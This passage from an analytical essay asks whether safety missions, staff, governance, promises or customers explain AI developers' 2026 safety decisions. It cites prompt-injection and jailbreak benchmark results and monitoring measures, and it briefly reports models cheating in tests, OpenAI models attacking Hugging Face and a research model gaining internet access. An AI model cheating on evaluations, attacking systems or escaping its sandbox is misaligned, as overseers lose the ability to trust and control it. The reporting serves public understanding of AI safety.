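The order near the top is also uncertain. With the margin of error, Opus 5.5's score ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's score. Gray Swan also has a connection to the winner, OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical advisor, according to Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Nothing suggests that it favored OpenAI, but the results are harder for outsiders to check because Gray Swan keeps the test questions secret to prevent developers from training on them.

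The UK institute's test in July had ranked the two companies in the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs per model, so these rates amount to about 60 and 37 attempts. The institute used older models and only cybersecurity tasks, so its results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they suggest that neither company has a lasting lead.

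Anthropic once had a clearer advantage in resisting manipulated inputs. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a single strong attack on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers given ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded more often, at rates as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Opus 4.5 again had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

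About a year later, Google had caught up. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon the best scores on Gray Swan's latest test, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Claude models were close behind. Google's AI lab did not begin with a safety mission, but it sells to many of the same businesses.

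Customer demand does much less to explain the safeguards against weapons misuse. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far easier to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

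Anthropic and OpenAI both did well on a protection that their customers have little reason to pay for. This is some evidence that something besides sales influenced them, and their founding missions are an obvious candidate. But four models are a small sample, and companies under close political scrutiny would want strong safeguards anyway. Google may have narrowed the gap since then. In Gray Swan's test of biological safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

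### When rivals catch up

As a developer's revenue grows, it has more sales to lose by neglecting its customers, so in a growing market commercial pressure makes it less likely to drop the protections they value. Customers can also quickly move some work to another developer. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of companies were already using or testing models from at least three families, which makes such a move fairly easy.

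The same pressure gives a developer little reason to work on protections that buyers don't notice, and it encourages the developer to weaken the filters and monitoring that slow buyers down.

Once rivals offer equally good protection, offering it is no longer evidence of a safety mission. A company interested only in profit would offer it too, as Google's progress on manipulated inputs suggests. The public would benefit if rivals caught up, though Anthropic would be less distinctive. Kolter told TechCrunch he hopes the tracker will lead AI companies to compete on safety as well as capability.

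A mission may still matter at the start of such a competition. Customers can't ask for a protection they have never heard of, so some developer has to build it and publish the results before anyone knows whether it will sell. Anthropic arguably did this for manipulated inputs, where it led the early tests and disclosed the most. But nobody has shown that Google improved because of Anthropic, and Google's customers had enough reason to demand the improvement themselves.

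## Which channel explains the times a developer gave up money or speed?

It is hard to tell why a developer keeps its ordinary safety measures. A company that blocks advice on weapons could be doing so to please its staff, trustees, customers or founders, and the filter would look the same in each case. Outsiders can learn more from a decision that sacrifices a lot of money or time, but only if the possible explanations lead to different predictions about what the company would do.

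Suppose an observer thinks that staff pressure and the founders' beliefs are equally likely to explain a company's conduct, and the company then refuses a lucrative contract. If staff pressure would have produced a refusal 60% of the time and the founders' beliefs 90% of the time, the observer should now be 60% confident that the founders' beliefs explain the conduct, only slightly up from 50%. But if the staff barely cared about the contract, and their pressure would have produced a refusal only 10% of the time, the observer should be 90% confident that the founders' beliefs explain it.

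Anthropic gave up money or speed three times in 2026, in decisions that people often cite as proof of its mission. It refused the Pentagon's terms, held back a model that was unusually good at hacking, and delayed training the next one. OpenAI also stopped work that year, for reasons that had less to do with a mission.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted a written promise that it would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts that the Pentagon refused and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei still said no, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person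 involved, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The contract alone was a small sacrifice. Even if Anthropic had earned all $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of the annual sales rate it reported in February. The label put much more at risk, because many large companies that buy Claude also sell to the military. Anthropic told a court in March that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. Amodei knew about the threat before he gave his final answer. If he had expected the label to cost $3 billion and thought there was a one in three chance that the Pentagon would follow through, the threat would have added $1 billion to the expected cost of refusing, five times the value of the contract.

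Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and has won in one. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She permanently blocked the measures at issue, including an order for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it. The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

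The other case concerned a Pentagon label, applied under a 2018 law on supply chain security, that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one on September 25 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Unlike Lin, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential rather than over Anthropic's public support for AI regulation. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

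The appeals court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic was therefore defending limits that had a practical effect on what the military could do with the model.

Anyone looking at staff pressure alone would have expected Anthropic to refuse, but its leaders seem to have wanted to refuse anyway, and there is no public evidence that the staff had to push them. Many AI researchers had objected to military work since Project Maven, and during the dispute hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind later backed Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over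 it. If rivals' employees cared this much, Anthropic's leaders had good reason to expect that giving in would cause trouble with their own.

Anthropic may also have kept the two limits because it had promised them publicly. They were simple, and Pentagon officials were discussing them openly, so Anthropic could not have abandoned them quietly. But its leaders did not treat every public promise as binding, since they dropped the pause commitment that same week.

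Customers are a weaker explanation. The Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart after the dispute became public, but businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and those with military contracts had good reason to want a settlement. Particle News, an aggregator, reported that the company's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it first filed for a stock market listing. Much of that growth came from coding tools. The growth shows that the dispute did not ruin Anthropic, but not that customers rewarded it, and Amodei could not have counted on either outcome in February.

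Some of the losses may still be to come. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that the government's actions and attitudes could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic also listed Amodei's own reputation among its risks, according to Nolan. These warnings are hard to weigh because companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out. A lawyer drafting a prospectus also has little reason to leave out a plausible risk.

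Anthropic's governance probably did more to protect Amodei when he refused the Pentagon than to make him refuse. Some of the company's investors complained that he would not listen even to experienced technology executives about the clash, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. At many start-ups, unhappy investors can threaten to replace the chief executive, but Anthropic's structure gave its investors much less power to do so.

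### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

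Anthropic gave up whatever its other customers would have paid for the most capable model it had. They could buy Claude Fable 5 by June, so the sacrifice lasted a couple of months. Mowshowitz reproduces a list in which Amodei includes the delayed release among choices he says were commercially costly and good for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had substantial costs, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't easily see.

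A shortage of computing power is one such consideration. Particle News reported that rapid growth in demand had strained Anthropic's supply, and a company that can't serve all its customers may lose no money by withholding a product. For example, suppose Anthropic can sell every unit of its computing power for $1 by running its older models. If each Mythos task uses five units and sells for $5, offering Mythos to everyone brings in no extra money, because every sale displaces $5 of other business. If customers would pay $8, the company gives up $3 on each Mythos task it declines to sell. Outsiders don't know the actual difference, so they can't calculate how much the restriction costs Anthropic.

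Limiting access had other commercial advantages. It generated a lot of publicity, made it harder for rivals to copy the model by training on its answers, and reduced the chance that Anthropic would have to answer for a serious crime committed with the model, such as a bank theft. Some of the organizations in Glasswing were also important customers or suppliers, and early access was a good way to please them.

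These advantages don't fully explain whom Anthropic chose. A company that only wanted to ration a scarce product could have sold it to whoever paid most. Anthropic instead gave scarce computing power to people who maintain widely used software, some of whom could not have paid for it. However, the credits and donations totaled at most $104 million, which is less than 1% of a year's sales at February's rate, and a conventional advertising campaign could cost as much.

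Promises can't explain why Anthropic held Mythos back, because the Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for hacking ability and so did not require Anthropic to do so. This case is therefore more useful for telling the explanations apart than the Pentagon dispute, in which nearly all of them predicted the same choice.

Customers had an unusually direct interest in the restriction, because criminals who bought a model that could break into common software would have used it against the banks, hospitals and cloud companies that buy Claude. A developer that wanted only to keep its largest customers might well have given those customers early access to the model.

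Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged the restricted release. This is a rare public sign of the trust taking a position on a particular model. But nobody has reported that the managers had planned a general release and changed their minds, so they may already have favored a restricted one.

A developer didn't need a founding mission to show this kind of caution in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. In 2019, OpenAI had similarly released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it was worried about misuse. Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders at the time, so he may have brought the practice to Anthropic.

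### Six weeks without pretraining

The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is the hardest of the three decisions to put a dollar figure on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Security here mainly meant protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei writes "we" throughout, so it isn't clear whether the managers, the board or the trustees first proposed the delay.

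The decision surprised people who had read the company's earlier statements. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI development and said that all the leading labs would have to take part, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. In September, Amodei described limits on the pace of progress as a step for the whole industry. Mowshowitz also read the October stock market filing as implying that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

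Mowshowitz's reading was reasonable and may have been right. He also judged that Anthropic was using the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company to investors. If so, the filing was a poor guide to what its leaders would do. Alternatively, they may not have considered the six-week delay a real slowdown, so it didn't conflict with their belief that serious pacing has to be collective.

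Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasters think this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic stopped one pretraining run but continued its research. Staff and AI systems can keep testing better methods during the delay, and the company can use them when the run starts. A model that begins training 42 days late may therefore be only a little behind where it would have been.

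Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", and both descriptions could be accurate. He is measuring time lost in a commercial race, where a rival's better model can take customers within weeks, while Lifland is measuring how much longer the public has before something dangerous arrives. But Lifland's estimate covers only timing. It leaves out the main benefit Anthropic claims, that the model will be better aligned and harder to steal when it arrives, and preventing a theft could justify a six-week delay.

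A less publicized measure may matter more. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For now, Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment.

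Readers of StanislavKrym's post looked for less flattering explanations for the delay. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end around the time a new Congress took office. Roger Dearnaley replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would be a more convincing sacrifice than letting a planned start date pass, because it slows the research that continued during the delay.

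Anthropic also had an obvious selfish reason to wait. A frontier model's weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could offer the same product without paying to train it. Any company might postpone an expensive training run for six weeks if it thought its security was too weak to prevent such a theft. Anthropic could easily afford the wait, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's calculation from its filing. It had also completed its stock market debut less than two weeks before the announcement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so it no longer had to worry about frightening off buyers for the new shares. Amodei said only that the decision was recent, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made it before or after the debut.

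Customer demand is a poor explanation for the delay, because most customers want better models sooner. Anthropic's promises also explain it poorly, because the company had given up its commitment to pause and had not replaced it with one that covered this situation. Staff pressure is a plausible explanation, given the July petition and the support among Anthropic's senior researchers for Jacob Coxon's warning. The founders' beliefs also fit, because Amodei had argued since September that the industry had to slow down.

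Anthropic could fairly easily rule out the suspicion that its schedule had a natural break in November. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine how a developer trains its models as well as the finished products. These evaluators could check whether Anthropic had planned a run for November and what it used its chips for instead.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 after something went wrong. Altman said that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its work. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI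 risk* (2026).

OpenAI also has a founding mission, so it can't show what a company without one would do. But its leaders didn't need a mission to stop in September. An accident changes the keep-or-drop inequality for any company, because regulators and partners are watching, customers are nervous, and a second accident would look like negligence in court. A chemical company that shuts a plant after a leak is likewise behaving sensibly, and the shutdown doesn't prove that it is devoted to humanity.

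Similarly, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training around the start of September, after its own accidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Two weeks earlier, while OpenAI paused, Anthropic said that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This counts against the view that a stronger safety mission reliably makes a company stop first, though OpenAI may simply have had the worse accident. But a company that has put a lot of effort into its safeguards can also be less inclined to stop because it trusts them.

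OpenAI's August pause is also some of the best evidence that written promises matter. Fortune reported that, separately from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had found that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework committed the company to pausing development when a model reached this level, and OpenAI announced the embarrassing result and stopped. The promise seems to have changed what the company did, or at least given it a respectable reason to do what the accident already required. Within weeks, however, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

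The pauses may not have been OpenAI's largest sacrifice. It has accepted a 20% overhead in computing power for a new system that monitors its AI models. If that applied to all its computing for a year, OpenAI would give up as much computing as in a complete shutdown of 73 days, compared with 11 days for the autumn pause. According to 虎嗅网, Altman also said it would be unwise to list the company's shares in 2026 because the work on safety and alignment was unfinished. Companies delay stock market listings for many reasons, though, and unfinished safety work sounds better than a low share price.

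These events also make Anthropic's November delay look less like an isolated act of conscience. In September Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic had no recent incident of its own before the delay, but OpenAI had a frightening one, which also meant that Anthropic would lose less ground by delaying. If OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day pause each set it back by their full length, it had lost 25 days. A 42-day delay would then put Anthropic only 17 days further behind than if neither company had stopped. The pauses covered different kinds of work, so the real figure could be quite different, but a developer loses less ground by slowing down when a competitor has just done the same.

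### Founders who would have done it anyway

Amodei's convictions could explain all three of Anthropic's decisions even if staff, trustees, promises and customers had no influence. The best evidence predates the company. According to 凤凰网, his safety team at OpenAI worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach human-level intelligence, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. He also pressed for reviews of whether research was too dangerous to share at a time when OpenAI was encouraging its staff to publish. He had no Long-Term Benefit Trust to answer to then, and no customers who had chosen Claude for its safety.

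Amodei has not become noticeably more commercial since. When one of Anthropic's directors suggested a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs, he refused on the spot. The company later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. He does not seem to be using safety mainly to sell software, though a reputation for not caring about money can also be good for business.

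Convictions are a weak explanation because they can account for almost anything. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%, and his company is training more capable models as fast as it thinks it safely can. The founders' concern for safety could explain why Anthropic refuses a contract, and their belief that a careful company has to stay in front could explain why it signs a huge deal for computing power. Amodei makes one firmer prediction, that Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only those leaders would know when they had reached that point.

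The founders' convictions also influence the channels. The founders hired the first employees, designed the trust and wrote the promises. An employee who would resign over a broken safety rule may be at Anthropic because Amodei persuaded them to join. If so, staff pressure comes partly, if indirectly, from the founders' convictions, and what matters is whether it would continue without the founders.

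The choice of which decisions to examine can also distort the answer. Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's failings also included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a hacking incident on misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. Amodei responded by listing the company's support for California's SB 53, its very strict filters on biology, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He called the computing deals ordinary business and conceded that the company could have handled the letter better.

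Both lists can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a company chooses between money and safety 20 times and picks safety eight times. Its chief executive can list eight sacrifices and a critic can list 12 failures, but neither list shows how often the company chooses safety, or whether it does so when the stakes are highest. The largest sum on Amodei's list is the gift of stock, which would have been worth about $70 billion at the listing price, but giving money to good causes doesn't make a model safer.

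### How to tell the channels apart

In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos and delayed its next training run, although no published promise required either and most buyers had no reason to want the delay. Promises and customers therefore can't explain every such decision. Staff, governance and the founders' convictions all remain possible explanations, because in each case they all favored caution or at least did not oppose it.

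We can tell those three channels apart only when one weakens and the others don't. The table shows what would likely happen to a safety measure if circumstances changed and only one channel were keeping it in place. For example, the founders' departure should endanger a measure that depends on their convictions, but not one that depends on customers.

Some of these tests will come soon, because Anthropic's early employees are about to be able to sell their shares and AI already does a growing part of its research. The test of what happens when the founders leave may not come for decades. Conduct that outsiders can't see is the most revealing, but it becomes evidence only when a leak, a lawsuit or an outside evaluator exposes it. METR's impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested is an early and slightly discouraging example. Several conditions will also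 change at once. A founder might leave in the same year that the staff become rich and a rival takes the lead, and any of those changes could explain why a measure disappeared that year.

| What changes | Staff | Governance | Promises | Customers | Founders' convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders leave | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | In danger |
| Early staff become rich and can sell their shares | Could strengthen or weaken | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
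| AI does most of the research | In danger | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The trust's directors lose their majority | Survives | In danger | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Nobody outside the company can see the measure | Survives if employees can see it | Survives if the trustees can see it | In danger | In danger | Survives |
| No published promise covers the measure | Survives | Survives | In danger | Survives | Survives |
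| Buyers are indifferent to the measure | Survives | Survives | Survives if others would punish a breach | In danger | Survives |
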